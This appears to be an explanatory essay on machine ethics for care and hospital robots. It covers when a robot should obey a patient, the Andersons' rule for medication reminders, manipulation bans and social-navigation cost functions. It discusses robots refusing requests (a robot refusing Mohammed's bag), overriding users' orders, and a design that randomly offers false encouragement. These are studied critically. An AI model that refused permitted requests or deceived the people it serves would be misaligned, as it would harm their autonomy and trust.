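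The doctor may know something that Emma does not. In *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents*, Anderson and Anderson (2019) discuss a patient who asks a care robot for a fourth glass of wine. The doctor might know that heavy drinking would be a sign of depression in this patient, or that alcohol would react dangerously with his medicine. They argue that if she has told the robot to contact her when he drinks more than a certain amount, it should do so and refuse the glass. This rule is more persuasive than a total ban, because the doctor has a specific reason and sets a threshold. A total ban could even be dangerous, since a heavy drinker who stops suddenly can have seizures.

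Still, if the patient does not know about the danger, the robot could tell him and then let him decide. A robot that reports every fourth glass also becomes the doctor's informant in the patient's home. The patient might ask a neighbour for the wine instead, and then nobody would keep track of how much he drinks.

The owner has the weakest claim, because owning the robot has nothing to do with what is good for Emma or what she wants. The doctor's claim is strongest when she knows of a serious danger that Emma is in no state to consider. Otherwise, Emma's claim should usually take priority.

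People's expectations may also depend on how the robot is introduced. In *Who's the Boss?*, Pu, Rogers and colleagues (2026) found that children allowed a robot more autonomy when it acted as a teacher, expected a classmate robot to behave as a peer, and expected a robot they were mentoring to defer to them. Adults might similarly accept a refusal from a robot nurse that they would resent from a household appliance.

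### When an order should be final

If the robot should usually follow Emma's wishes, it still has to work out what they are. It could do what she says, or it could infer what she wants from her past orders and act on that. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) compares these two approaches mathematically.

In their model, a person repeatedly gives orders and the robot chooses whether to follow each one. The value of an action to the person depends on its features, such as its taste or its effect on health, and on how much the person cares about each:

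R(*a*) = θ₁ · φ₁(*a*) + θ₂ · φ₂(*a*) + …

Here φ₁ and φ₂ are the features, and θ₁ and θ₂ are the weights that the person gives them. The person knows the weights and the robot does not. The person also makes mistakes, but makes costly ones less often:

probability of ordering *a* ∝ exp(R(*a*)/β).

The orders become more random as β increases. The obedient robot always carries out the order. The inferring robot estimates the weights from all the orders so far and takes the best action under that estimate.

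With an accurate model of the person, the best robot that infers what the person wants never does worse on average than one that obeys every order. It can always follow the order, and it departs from it only when it expects something else to be better. If the person sometimes makes mistakes, the inferring robot does better, but only by disobeying, since an obedient robot carries out the mistaken orders too. The more mistakes the person makes, the more the inferring robot can eventually gain, although it also takes longer to learn from their orders.

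Suppose Emma values tea at 2 and wine at 1, giving her health as much weight as she thinks it deserves. With β = 1, she orders tea on 73 per cent of evenings and wine, out of habit, on the other 27 per cent. The obedient robot gives her an average value of 0.73 × 2 + 0.27 × 1 = 1.73. Once the inferring robot learns that she prefers tea, it brings tea every evening and gives her an average of 2.

Now suppose Emma makes no mistakes. She orders wine on 27 per cent of evenings because her sister is visiting, and on those evenings she values wine at 2 and tea at 1. The robot's model does not include visitors. It receives the same mixture of orders as before, concludes the wine is a mistake, and brings tea.

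| Why Emma orders wine | Robot that obeys | Robot that infers |
|---|---|---|
| Habit, though she would prefer tea | 1.73 | 2.00 |
| Her sister is visiting | 2.00 | 1.73 |

The inferring robot cannot tell these cases apart, because its model lacks the one feature that distinguishes them. Milli and colleagues found the same problem in simulations with ten possible actions and ten features. A robot whose model lacked some of the features that mattered disobeyed too often and could do worse than one that always obeyed. Adding irrelevant features to the model made the robot more obedient than it needed to be, but it still did better than the always-obedient robot. A designer who is unsure what people care about should therefore err on the side of including too many features.

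*ICRA Roboethics Challenge 2023* (Paster, Rogers and colleagues, 2023), an entry to a later roboethics contest, shows how easily a robot could make this kind of mistake. In its scenario, Mohammed is a care-home resident with breathing problems and depression who misses smoking, which the home does not allow. He asks the robot to help him relax by fetching a bag that may contain cigarettes, and the robot offers him chewing gum instead. When he insists on the bag, the robot infers that he wants to smoke and refuses. But the robot recognises only gum, meditation and smoking as ways for him to relax. Paster and colleagues admit that he might want a phone from the bag, and that they assume he shares the robot's goal of protecting his health when he might prefer to smoke.

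Milli and colleagues propose a way for a robot to detect that its model is missing something. The robot obeys every order for an initial period (ten orders in their simulation). For each order, it also works out what it would have done if that order were its only evidence about the person. They recommend an estimation method that chooses the feature weights that make the order most likely. With this method, the robot should nearly always agree with a single order. If it often disagrees, the features in its model can't explain the orders, and it should keep obeying. This check might not catch the sister's visits, since an order for wine is consistent with a model that includes only drinks.

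They conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to follow orders, but for now should err on the side of obedience without obeying every order. In one of their examples, a self-driving car should give up control to an owner who thinks it is going too fast in the snow, but should not let a child switch on manual driving by accident.

The inferring robot tries to serve Emma's own preferences, so none of this gives a doctor the right to overrule her. If she has considered her health and would still rather drink, a robot with a perfect model of her will bring the drink. The theory also assumes that she has one stable set of preferences. Milli and colleagues acknowledge that people's mistakes do not really follow their formula, and mention other research that models people as inconsistent over time. Such models may describe addiction better.

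A reasonable rule for Emma would be for the robot to tell her once about any danger she may not know of, then treat her order as final. The exceptions would be orders that endanger someone else, orders she gives when too drunk to decide, and orders that break limits she agreed to while sober. A home's robot has less reason to obey Mohammed if he wants to smoke indoors, since other residents would breathe the smoke. But it should fetch the bag, because it does not know what is inside.

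A robot controlled by a foundation model may not be very good at following instructions or inferring what people want. When Han and colleagues told models to prioritise a value that matched their existing tendencies, the models chose correctly 65 to 80 per cent of the time. When the value conflicted with those tendencies, they mostly failed, doing about as well as random guessing. Misunderstanding was only part of the problem, because even models that recognised which value an action served did little better. Most of the models were small, and extra training helped a great deal, raising one model's score on the conflicting cases from 18 to 78 per cent. A household that only tells its robot whose wishes come first may therefore find that the robot still follows the priorities it learned in the maker's training.

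### Several users, one robot

Milli's robot has to please only one person, but recent home robots have to deal with several, and some designs choose a principal user in advance. The home robot in *COMMET* follows its user's predicted preferences, but it also assigns each conflict one of three levels of emergency, which affects how far it may compromise. Choosing a principal user does not help if two people have an equal right to give orders.

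*Multi-User Personalisation in Human-Robot Interaction* (Civit, Andriella and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot that tests older patients for frailty. The robot is meant to consider both views when a patient and a caregiver disagree about whether to repeat a test that went wrong. Each chooses arguments from a list that the researchers drew up with healthcare professionals and patients. The robot adds arguments from its own observations, such as signs that the patient might fall.

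Every argument and both options have a starting score, τ, between 0 and 1. For each option, the robot adds the strengths of the arguments in favour and subtracts the strengths of those against, which gives a total E. The option's final strength is then:

τ + (1 − τ) · E²/(1 + E²) if E is positive, and τ − τ · E²/(1 + E²) otherwise.

In one example, the caregiver gives two arguments for repeating the test, the patient says he is short of time, and every starting score is 0.5. For repeating, E = 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.5 = 0.5, so its strength is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6. Not repeating has a strength of 0.4, so the robot repeats the test. Then the patient loses his balance. The robot adds the risk of falling, with a strength of 0.6, as an argument against repeating. The strengths become 0.495 for repeating and 0.505 for not repeating.

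This method lets people see which argument changed the result and object to it. But the robot treats a difference of 0.01 the same as a difference of 0.2, even though all the scores started at 0.5, a value chosen for convenience. Civit and colleagues also tried every combination of arguments in their example. When the patient wanted to repeat a test and the caregiver did not, the patient won in 1.6 per cent of combinations. When the caregiver wanted to repeat it and the patient did not, the patient won in 83 per cent. The robot was mostly favouring caution, because the risk of falling counted against repeating the test whoever wanted it. These figures do not show how often each combination would come up in a clinic, where the team has yet to test the method.

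Civit and colleagues consider giving caregivers' health arguments higher starting scores because of their expertise, but warn that this could systematically favour caregivers at the expense of patients' autonomy. The method can favour caregivers even with equal starting scores, because someone who gives more arguments gets more weight. If Emma's only argument were that she wants a drink, and her doctor gave two against it, she would lose by 0.6 to 0.4.

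## The medication reminder: rules learned from ethicists' judgments

Civit and colleagues gave every argument the same starting score for convenience. Patients might have more reason to accept a rule if its numbers came from people who had thought hard about such conflicts. Michael Anderson, a computer scientist at the University of Hartford, and Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher at the University of Connecticut, have spent years trying to derive rules for machines from the judgments of ethicists.

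The main example is a robot that reminds a patient to take a medicine. If the patient refuses, the robot can accept the refusal or notify an overseer, such as a nurse or doctor. Notifying someone may protect the patient's health, but it also bypasses the decision of an adult who is entitled to refuse.

The Andersons borrow the idea of a prima facie duty from the philosopher W. D. Ross. Such a duty binds unless another duty overrides it. People should keep their promises, for example, but should break a trivial one to prevent serious harm. Ross's followers never gave a formula for deciding which duty takes priority. The Andersons thought a computer could find one if ethicists first decided enough particular cases.

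### From cases to a rule

In 2013, Anderson and Anderson, in *GENETH*, described a program that does this through a dialogue with an ethicist. For each action, the ethicist enters a score on each duty, which is positive if the action satisfies the duty, negative if it violates it and 0 if the duty is not involved. The program, GenEth, then subtracts one action's score from the other's:

Δd = d(notify) − d(do not notify).

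If notifying scores 1 for preventing harm and doing nothing scores −1, the harm difference is 1 − (−1) = 2. A positive harm difference means notifying does more to prevent harm than doing nothing.

GenEth starts with no duties and learns them from cases. In the first case, the patient refuses a drug and will be harmed without it. The ethicist answers that the robot should notify someone, and the program adds a duty to minimise harm.

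In the second case, the drug would only make the patient a little more comfortable, and the ethicist thinks the robot should not notify anyone. GenEth infers a duty to minimise benefit, because the better action produces less of it. The ethicist rejects this absurd suggestion, which leaves nothing in favour of the better action. The program then prompts the ethicist for what is missing, and the ethicist enters respect for the patient's autonomy.

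In the third case, the drug would make debilitating symptoms vanish, and the ethicist says the robot should notify. But this case has the same scores as the second, where the ethicist gave the opposite answer, and the same scores cannot justify both. The ethicist resolves the contradiction by widening the scale for benefit, so that notifying scores 2 and doing nothing scores −2.

| What the refused drug would do | Right action | Harm difference | Benefit difference | Autonomy difference |
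|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prevent harm | Notify | 2 | 0 | −2 |
| Give a little comfort | Do not notify | 0 | 2 | −2 |
| Remove debilitating symptoms | Notify | 0 | 4 | −2 |

GenEth then finds the most general rule that fits. It begins with a rule so permissive that any action counts as preferable to any other, and it treats the reverse of each case as a wrong answer. It raises the minimum difference for each duty step by step until the rule excludes every wrong answer. If this also excludes a right answer, the program adds another clause to cover it. For these three cases the result is to notify if:

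- Δharm ≥ 1, or
- Δbenefit ≥ 3, or
- Δharm ≥ −1 and Δbenefit ≥ −3 and Δautonomy ≥ −1.

For the drug that gives a little comfort, the differences are 0 for harm, 2 for benefit and −2 for autonomy. Harm is below 1, benefit is below 3, and autonomy is too low for the last clause, so the robot does not notify anyone. If the benefit difference were 3, the second clause would apply and the robot would notify someone. No ethicist considered a case with a benefit difference of 3. The program set the threshold at 3 because that is the lowest whole number that excludes the comfort case.

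The rule uses thresholds. Once the harm difference reaches 1, the first clause applies however much autonomy is lost, whereas in a weighted sum a large enough loss of autonomy would outweigh the harm. Anderson and Anderson (2014), in *GenEth*, say they had already proved that fixed weights cannot capture how duties relate to one another. But these three cases do not need thresholds, because weights of 4 for harm, 3 for autonomy and 2 for benefit give the same answers.

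The rule also has a flaw, which is that both actions can count as preferable when the differences fall exactly on its thresholds. If the differences are 0 for harm, 3 for benefit and −2 for autonomy, notifying is preferable by the second clause. But if the two actions swap places, the differences become 0, −3 and 2, which satisfy the last clause, so not notifying is preferable as well. The Andersons' method lets the robot choose either action in a tie like this. The same can happen with a harm difference of 1. The cases in the 2013 paper avoid the problem because the ethicist gave the two actions opposite scores, which makes every difference an even number, but a doctor's estimates might not follow that pattern.

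A fourth case exposed a gap in the rule. The drug again offers only a small benefit, but the patient does not respond. The ethicist wanted the robot to notify someone, and GenEth detected a contradiction with the earlier comfort case. The ethicist then added a duty of interaction, which has its own clause in the final rule. The robot now notifies someone if the patient stays silent, but it accepts a clear refusal of the same drug. Yet Anderson and Anderson later printed the shorter rule, without this clause, in *Toward ethical intelligent autonomous healthcare agents*. A robot following that version could leave an unconscious patient alone because the missed drug was unimportant.

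### The rule in a robot

GenEth rediscovered a rule that the Andersons already had, but with fewer assumptions about which duties matter. *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (2020) notes that their earlier programs, MedEthEx in 2006 and EthEl in 2007, existed only as software. By 2010 they had put the rule into Nao, a humanoid robot made by the French company Aldebaran Robotics. They believed it was the first robot to choose its actions by an ethical principle.

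Scientific American's *Robot Be Good*, which the Andersons wrote themselves, explains what the overseer, typically a physician, enters at the start:

- when the patient should take the drug;
- the most harm that could result from missing it, and how long that harm would take to occur;
- the most good the drug could do, and how long before the patient would lose that benefit.

The robot uses these figures to calculate how far each action satisfies or violates the three duties, and it updates the results as time passes. It can walk to the patient, bring the medicine and talk. It reminds the patient when the rule favours a reminder, and e-mails the overseer only when the patient could come to harm or lose considerable benefit. The Andersons count both reminding the patient too often and notifying the overseer too soon as violations of the patient's autonomy.

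Their later paper describes a hypothetical full day for such a robot in a care home. A resident who is deep in conversation tells the robot that he will take his medicine later. The medicine is only for comfort at that point, so the robot accepts the delay. Later, information from his doctor indicates that he will soon be in a lot of pain without it. When he ignores a second reminder and an explanation, the robot goes to find a nurse. It responds differently to the two similar refusals because the expected harm has grown.

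Anderson, Anderson and Berenz, in *Toward Ethical Autonomous Systems*, set out a more elaborate version as a table of six actions and seven duties. The robot can charge its battery, remind the patient, engage with the patient, warn, notify or look for a task. The added duties include keeping commitments, staying charged and keeping the patient from being immobile for too long. In their example, warning the patient lowers the autonomy score by 1 point and notifying the overseer lowers it by 2. The robot chooses to remind the patient, the only action with a positive score for keeping commitments. Anderson, Anderson and Berenz (2019), in *A Value-Driven Eldercare Robot*, applied the approach to a simulated and a physical robot.

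A robot built this way can explain its actions. *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018) explains that GenEth can report how two options compared on each feature and then cite the rule. Each clause of the rule can also be traced to the cases behind it. A nurse could therefore ask why the robot had e-mailed her about one patient and not another, and get an answer she could dispute.

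### Testing the rule on ethicists

To check the rules, the Andersons devised an "Ethical Turing Test". Alan Turing's test was of whether a machine could pass for a person in conversation. In the Andersons' version, ethicists and the machine respond to the same dilemmas, and the machine passes if enough of its answers match theirs.

Anderson and Anderson gave five ethicists 28 multiple-choice questions on medication reminders, patients who refuse treatment, search and rescue, and assisted driving. The ethicists agreed with the system in 123 of 140 answers, or 88 per cent. All five agreed with it on 17 of the questions, and a majority did on the other 11.

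These figures somewhat overstate the system's performance. One of the five was the project's own ethicist, who agreed with it every time. Without that person, agreement falls to 95 of 112 answers, or 85 per cent. About 60 per cent of the questions were also cases that GenEth had learned from, so the test mostly showed that other ethicists shared the judgments built into the rules. It is weaker evidence of how well the rules would handle new situations. The Andersons suggested that rewording the questions to make the ethical features clearer would improve the result, but this could raise agreement without improving any rule.

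The researchers also took the majorities as evidence of a consensus. Five people choosing between two actions will always produce a majority, so a majority alone is weak evidence. It is more significant that the majority agreed with the system in every dilemma. The most contested questions were about whether a health worker should try again to change the mind of a patient who has refused treatment, which is worryingly similar to the medication case.

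### The case for ethicists

The Andersons do not think ethics is a matter of opinion. They argue that ethicists agree about many particular cases, but that people hear mostly about the difficult ones. They also expect people to agree more easily on how machines should treat us than on how we should treat one another. This is plausible for a medication robot. Two people who disagree about assisted dying may still agree that a robot should report a missed heart drug but not a missed vitamin.

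The Andersons think a machine should not make decisions on which ethicists disagree. If there is no consensus for a whole domain, they say, it would be unwise to let autonomous systems operate there. This policy would sometimes rule out using a robot at all, whereas an engineer who surveys the public can always pick the most popular answer, however close the vote.

GenEth can also help when ethicists disagree, because it shows whether they see different features in a case, score them differently or weigh them differently. In their reply to critics, Anderson and Anderson add that the process forces people to examine inconsistencies in their judgments. In the case of the silent patient, for example, the contradiction in the scores revealed the difference between refusing and not answering, which an engineer might have missed.

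Under their policy, someone still has to decide how much disagreement is too much. If two dissenters out of five are not too many, few domains would be off limits.

### Who chooses the ethicists, and who scores the duties

A different panel might have produced different cases. Misselhorn (2019) points out in *A Softwaremodule for an Ethical Elder Care Robot. Design and Implementation* that Ross relied on the moral convictions of "thoughtful and well-educated people". The Andersons narrowed this group to ethicists. Misselhorn doubts that ethicists are experts in the way engineers are, because ethicists disagree so much about basic principles. She would ask the patients, relatives and caregivers whom the robot affects.

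She recognises that some old people feel so useless that they no longer believe they deserve treatment, and that a robot following their wishes would reinforce this belief. She proposes discussing such views with them in interviews and focus groups instead of letting ethicists decide for them.

*Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (2019) questions whether anyone could show that ethicists' intuitions are better than other people's. To check, we would need to know the right principles independently, and then we could program those without consulting ethicists. Patients' intuitions are no easier to verify, but patients should also be heard because they live with the robot's decisions. Ethicists' claim to be heard rests entirely on their knowledge, which seems most useful for finding considerations that others have missed. It is less useful for deciding how much comfort matters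 to a particular patient.

The scores matter at least as much as the choice of ethicists. The rule depends on whether a benefit is "small" or "considerable", and in the Nao version the physician supplies that estimate, which the ethicists would not have seen when they approved the rule. Suppose a patient refuses a sleeping pill because her son is phoning late that evening. The robot reports her if her doctor has entered a good night's sleep as a considerable benefit, but not if he has entered it as a small one. A doctor who is afraid of being blamed could enter serious harm for every drug, and the robot would then never accept a refusal.

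The choice of duties also matters. Misselhorn argues that three duties are too few for elder care, because they leave out dignity and privacy and do not separate physical health from mental well-being. The rule does not account for who owns the robot either, which mattered to many people in the poll about alcohol.

### Where the patient's feelings appear

Under the three duties, comfort counts as a benefit and pain can count as a harm, but a patient's fear or annoyance has no score of its own. A refusal counts the same for autonomy whether the patient is watching television or is terrified of the drug. The more elaborate version of the robot considers ten things it can perceive, including a low battery, a refused medicine and an ignored warning, but none is an emotion.

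The Andersons had anticipated a related objection, that a machine without emotions cannot appreciate other people's. They reply in Scientific American that emotions often lead people to behave badly or to favour those close to them. They argue that a machine could be impartial and still perceive people's emotions and include them in its calculations. They may be right, but the rule they published has no input for people's emotions.

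This could matter medically as well as morally. A patient may be frightened because the last dose made him so dizzy that he nearly fell. The robot would record a refusal and perhaps e-mail the doctor that he had not taken the drug, but it would not report the dizziness, which the doctor most needed to know about.

Misselhorn also objects that the rule is the same for everyone. She proposes a robot that learns how its user ranks values such as autonomy, health and privacy, first from the user's answers to example situations and then from feedback on its decisions. If a resident had not moved for a while, the robot would check more readily on one who fears falling than on one who hates being disturbed. When she wrote, nobody had built such a system. It would also need a limit on how far it follows these preferences in an emergency, because a person who values being left alone may still want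 help after a stroke.

### A ban on manipulation, then a ranking

Wilson's *Robot Assistance in Medication Management Tasks*, a proposal from Tufts University, begins with Patty, a patient who must take her medicine on schedule but is too upset to want it, and her robot, SAM. The scenario comes from Wilson, Scheutz and Briggs (2016), *Reflections on the design challenges prompted by affect-aware socially assistive robots*. SAM has four options: exploit Patty's attachment to it by crying or threatening to shut down, give her the medicine against her will, reason with her, or express concern and listen.

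In Wilson's design, a hard limit stops SAM from using emotional manipulation, however well it works. Wilson also notes that forcing the medicine on Patty could amount to battery. SAM then ranks the permitted actions by simulating the results of each and adding up their value. Two multipliers adjust these values. One reflects empathy, and the other gives more weight to anything that serves as a means to the goal, so harming someone to achieve the goal counts for more than harming them as a side effect.

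Suppose, with invented numbers, that reasoning with Patty gets the medicine taken on time, which earns 5 points, but upsets her further, which loses 2. Listening to her delays the medicine, which then earns only 1 point, but relieves her distress, which earns 1 more. Reasoning scores 5 − 2 = 3 and listening scores 1 + 1 = 2, so SAM reasons with her. If empathy doubles the points for her feelings, reasoning scores 5 − 4 = 1 and listening scores 1 + 2 = 3, so SAM listens.

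Patty's distress therefore affects what SAM does, which was impossible under the Andersons' rule. But someone still has to choose the multiplier, and if it is too high, SAM will listen sympathetically while a vital dose becomes dangerously late. The ban also requires a definition of manipulation, because a robot that expresses concern it does not feel to win Patty's trust is also using her attachment, although more gently than one that cries.

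Wilson reported that the model of empathy had closely matched people's judgments in trolley problems, which ask whether to let a runaway trolley kill five people or one, but he had not yet tested it on medication. Wilson, Tickle-Degnen and Scheutz, in *Challenges in Designing a Fully Autonomous Socially Assistive Robot*, later compared evaluations by students and people with Parkinson's disease, and found that the patients had needs the students did not. They urged researchers to involve the intended users as early as possible, which supports Misselhorn's objection to letting others judge on patients' behalf.

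### Several theories in one robot

Chen, Arkin and colleagues at Georgia Tech doubted that anyone would agree on a single ethical theory for robots. In *Case-Based Robotic Architecture with Multiple Underlying Ethical Frameworks for Human-Robot Interaction*, they therefore gave a Nao robot separate sets of cases for utilitarianism, Kantian ethics, social justice theory, the ethics of care and virtue ethics, plus a sixth set for the morality of ordinary people. The cases came from surveys that 22 ethics experts and 100 members of the public completed in early 2020.

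The robot helps an older adult practise sorting pills. When the person makes a mistake, the robot can point it out or offer false encouragement to keep the person from giving up. It looks up the case that matches the person's performance (acceptable or poor) and mood (calm or frustrated). For each case, the researchers used the survey to derive a probability for each action. The robot picks an action at random according to those probabilities.

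Frustration is an explicit input, so the robot can respond differently to two people who make the same mistake. However, someone has to select the theory in advance, so the question of who sets the rules becomes one of who chooses the theory. The random draw is stranger, because if a case gave honesty a probability of 70 per cent, the robot would lie to three people in ten. The Andersons would keep the robot out of situations on which ethicists seriously disagree, whereas here that disagreement becomes a probability that the robot will deceive someone. This seems unwise for pill sorting, since someone who believes a wrongly filled box is correct may take the wrong pills. Chen and colleagues had not yet tested whether people would find the robot's behaviour acceptable.

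### Since 2025

Two designs from 2025, Civit and colleagues' frailty-testing robot and COMMET, give patients and users a larger part in setting the rule than the Andersons did. The Andersons have also widened their own approach. As of November 2025, the project list on their website, Machine Ethics, included work begun in 2020 on bringing public opinion into policy decisions. The newest entry on the list dated from 2022.

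These newer methods can still protect a patient less than the Andersons' rule does. In Civit's method, a caregiver can outweigh a patient just by giving more arguments, but under the Andersons' rule, a patient's clear refusal of a minor drug stands unless someone raises the scores.

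## Robots moving among people: comfort as a cost

A medication robot can wait for a patient's answer before it contacts a doctor. A delivery robot coming up behind the same patient in a corridor has a second or two to choose a path, and it makes choices like this all day. Engineers usually reduce them to arithmetic. The planner, which is the program that picks the robot's path, gives every possible path a score:

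score = T + *w* · D.

T is the travel time in seconds, D is the discomfort the path causes people nearby, and *w* is the number of seconds that one unit of discomfort is worth. The planner picks the path with the lowest score. Like the earlier corridor example, this is a weighted sum, but of costs instead of benefits. If *w* is zero, the robot ignores discomfort. As *w* rises, the robot accepts longer delays to reduce it.

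### Three routes past a patient

In an invented example, a robot needs to get past a patient with a drip stand. It can squeeze by, leave a little more room, or take another corridor.

| Route | Time | Discomfort | Score at *w* = 10 | Score at *w* = 20 | Score at *w* = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 20 s | 0.6 | 26 | 32 | 38 |
| Middle | 26 s | 0.4 | 30 | 34 | 38 |
| Detour | 30 s | 0.1 | 31 | 32 | 33 |

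The robot takes the direct route when discomfort has a weight of 10 and the detour when the weight is 30. The detour takes 10 seconds longer but causes 0.5 units less discomfort, so the two routes tie at a weight of 10 ÷ 0.5 = 20 seconds per unit. Above that weight, the robot takes the detour.

The robot never chooses the middle route, because that route beats the direct one only when *w* is above 30 and beats the detour only when *w* is below about 13. An engineer who gradually raises the weight to make the robot slightly more polite will see no change until *w* reaches 20, when the robot switches from the direct route straight to the detour.

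A hard limit on discomfort can make the middle route the best choice. If the robot may not cause more than 0.4 of discomfort, it cannot take the direct route, and the middle route is the faster of the two that remain.

The weighted sum's result makes some sense. If the robot took the direct route on six trips out of ten and the detour on the other four, it would average 24 seconds and 0.4 of discomfort, which is as comfortable as the middle route and 2 seconds faster. A hospital that looked only at monthly averages would have no reason to choose the middle route. But six in ten patients would experience a discomfort of 0.6, and if that is enough to frighten someone, the limit is the better rule.

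A limit of 0.4 is also crude because it treats 0.4 and 0.1 as equally good. The robot would choose the middle route even if the detour took only half a second longer, and it would reject a route that scored 0.41 however much time that route saved. An engineer can combine the two methods by applying the limit first and then scoring the remaining routes. With a limit of 0.4 and a weight of 20, the robot takes the detour, because its total is 32 and the middle route's is 34.

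The result also depends on the discomfort scale, because someone has to decide whether 0.6 is only six times as bad as 0.1. If the engineer cubes the discomfort figures, so that severe discomfort counts for much more relative to mild discomfort, the robot takes the middle route at any weight between about 40 and 63. It seems sensible to set a limit on the discomfort anyone should have to put up with, and to use the weight only for discomfort below that limit.

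### How discomfort becomes a number

Roboticists do not agree on what makes a robot's path acceptable. After a symposium in 2022, 31 of them wrote *Principles and Guidelines for Evaluating Social Robot Navigation Algorithms* (Francis, Pérez-D'Arpino and colleagues, 2023; published in a journal in February 2025). They say that a socially navigating robot reaches its goals while adjusting its behaviour so that the experience of those around it "is not degraded or is even enhanced".

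"Principles and Guidelines for Evaluating Social Robot Navigation Algorithms" lists eight principles: safety, comfort, legibility (moving so people can tell where the robot is going), politeness, following social norms, understanding others, taking the initiative, and suiting the context. A planner can treat the first seven as aims alongside the task, while the context determines how much each one counts. In a hospital, politeness matters less for a robot rushing an emergency drug to a doctor than for one delivering mail.

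Taken literally, the definition is stricter than this method, because it forbids a robot from making anyone's experience worse. The method lets the emergency robot be rude, even though that makes the corridor less pleasant for everyone in it. Weighing comfort against the task is easier to defend than a hard limit, since few patients would want a doctor to wait for a drug so that a robot could be polite.

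The guidelines define comfort as the absence of annoyance and stress. A robot can make people uncomfortable by coming too close, cutting them off, driving at the wrong speed, or moving jerkily. Distance is the easiest of these to measure. Researchers often divide personal space into zones, such as an "intimate" zone that extends 0.45 metres from the body and a "personal" zone that extends to 1.2 metres.

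The direction from which a robot approaches also matters. *CALM* (Gao, Zhu and Zhuang, 2027), a conference paper, follows an older model in which personal space extends two thirds as far to the side as to the front, and half as far behind. It uses these proportions only for illustration, because Gao, Zhu and Zhuang tested only approaches from the front.

A simple invented formula can combine distance, direction and speed:

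discomfort at each moment = *v* · (1 − *d*/ρ), or zero if *d* is greater than ρ.

Here *v* is the robot's speed in metres per second, *d* is its distance from the person, and ρ is how far the person's personal space extends toward the robot. Suppose ρ is 1.2 metres in front, 0.8 to the side and 0.6 behind. A robot moving at 0.5 metres per second, 0.6 metres away, causes discomfort of 0.25 in front, 0.125 at the side and zero behind. The zero looks wrong for the patient in the corridor, who cannot see the robot coming and might be badly startled, so a formula like this needs checking against what people report.

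Researchers usually measure comfort with a questionnaire. Francis and colleagues describe ratings from people who have met the robot as the gold standard, and suggest questions such as "How safe was the robot's motion?", with answers from "unsafe" to "safe". But surveys are slow and expensive, long ones produce less reliable answers, and stopping people to ask how they feel disrupts the encounter. Engineers therefore also use proxies computed from the robot's movements, such as the time left before a collision or how much of the path brings the robot within half a metre of someone. Recent reviews have counted nearly a hundred measures. Researchers can also train a model to predict people's ratings, but Francis and colleagues found none that suited every robot and setting.

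### Eighty people and two robots

The route example assumes that a robot has to give up time to make people comfortable. Stratton, Singamaneni and colleagues (2026), in *How Human Motion Prediction Quality Shapes Social Robot Navigation Performance*, collected evidence on this at the University of Michigan and at LAAS-CNRS, a laboratory in Toulouse. Technical faults reduced the 96 participants to 80 for the analysis, 40 at each site. Most were men under 30, and on average they rated their experience with robots at about 3.5 out of 5.

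Participants worked in pairs in a square 3.5 metres on each side. They built towers of coloured blocks on six small tables while a robot drove from table to table, supposedly to monitor their progress. The blocks were laid out so that everyone kept crossing paths. In Michigan, the robot was a Stretch, a slim model weighing 24.5 kilograms. In Toulouse, it was a PR2, the model from the mail-robot pilot, which is twice as wide and weighs 227 kilograms. Neither could go faster than 0.3 metres per second, much slower than a normal walk.

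The planner sampled 2,000 possible movements at a time and scored them with a weighted sum:

J = a_g · J_g + a_d · J_d + a_o · J_o.

J_g is the robot's squared distance from its goal, J_d increases as the robot enters people's personal space, and J_o penalises leaving the square. The a's are the weights. All five trials used the same planner but differed in how it predicted people's movements. In one trial the robot ignored people altogether. In the others it assumed they would stand still, assumed they would keep walking at the same velocity, used a model trained on recordings of pedestrians, or used a method that models people and robots as cooperating to avoid each other.

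After each trial of about three and a half minutes, participants rated their discomfort on nine-point scales. They also completed the NASA-TLX, a standard workload questionnaire covering mental effort, frustration and four other factors. Motion tracking recorded how many goals people and robots reached per second, how direct their paths were, and how sharply they changed speed.

Stratton and colleagues found that more accurate predictions were associated with lower productivity for the people and for the team, and had no clear relation to reported discomfort. They had expected accuracy to improve both productivity and comfort. One reason for the result may be that an average error does not show what kind of mistake the robot made. For example, a robot that underestimates someone's speed may try to cross in front of them without enough time and block their way.

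The robot that ignored people reached its goals fastest, and its teams were more productive than those with either of the two more sophisticated methods. But participants found it less comfortable than the robot with the trained model. A hospital that judged robots only by the number of deliveries might well choose the less comfortable robot.

The team then looked for links between how the robots moved and how people moved and felt. At both sites, people walked faster when the robot took longer, less direct paths. In Toulouse, people felt more discomfort when the robot moved faster and more directly, and they took more roundabout paths when it moved faster. The link with discomfort did not appear in Michigan.

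These results fit a trade-off, but they are correlations from an exploratory analysis. People who hurry about may force a robot to swerve, so the causation could partly run the other way. Even the "faster" speeds were very slow. The link with discomfort appeared only in Toulouse, perhaps because of the PR2's size, but the sites also differed in the participants' ages and culture, and Stratton and colleagues say they cannot separate these factors.

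People's comfort can also sometimes be improved at no loss to the task. With the trained model, people moved more smoothly than with the two simplest predictions, and the team got just as much done. A planner that only chooses between fixed routes would miss improvements like this, because it gives each route a single discomfort figure however well the robot drives it.

### Arms, speed and distance

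A robot can also change its posture. In the experiment by Gao and colleagues, a humanoid robot 1.18 metres tall walked towards a seated person at 0.4 metres per second, starting 3.5 metres away. The 41 participants pressed a mouse button when the robot was as close as they found comfortable. Each did this eight times, with the robot's arms reaching forward 0, 25, 35 or 45 centimetres, in a room either 2.5 or 5 metres wide. After each approach they answered five questions about safety, intimidation, intrusion, predictability and confinement. An eye tracker recorded their pupils.

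In the narrow room, people stopped the robot at an average of 62 centimetres with its arms down and 98 centimetres with its arms straight out. In the wide room, the averages were 66 and 98 centimetres. Comfort fell from a little over 4 to about 3 on a seven-point scale.

The arms reached 45 centimetres further, but people kept the robot's body only 31 to 36 centimetres further away, so its hands came closer to them than its chest had with the arms down. People may have judged the distance by both the hands and the body. Gao and colleagues note that their measurements cannot separate the effect of the robot's extra length from that of any fear of being touched.

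Room width had no detectable effect on where people stopped the robot. But 36 of the 41 said they felt more constrained by the robot in the narrow room. Comfort ratings were slightly lower overall in that room, and people's pupils widened more. Pupils also respond to attention, so pupil widening is not a direct measure of fear. An engineer who recorded only stopping distances would have missed the added discomfort in the narrow room.

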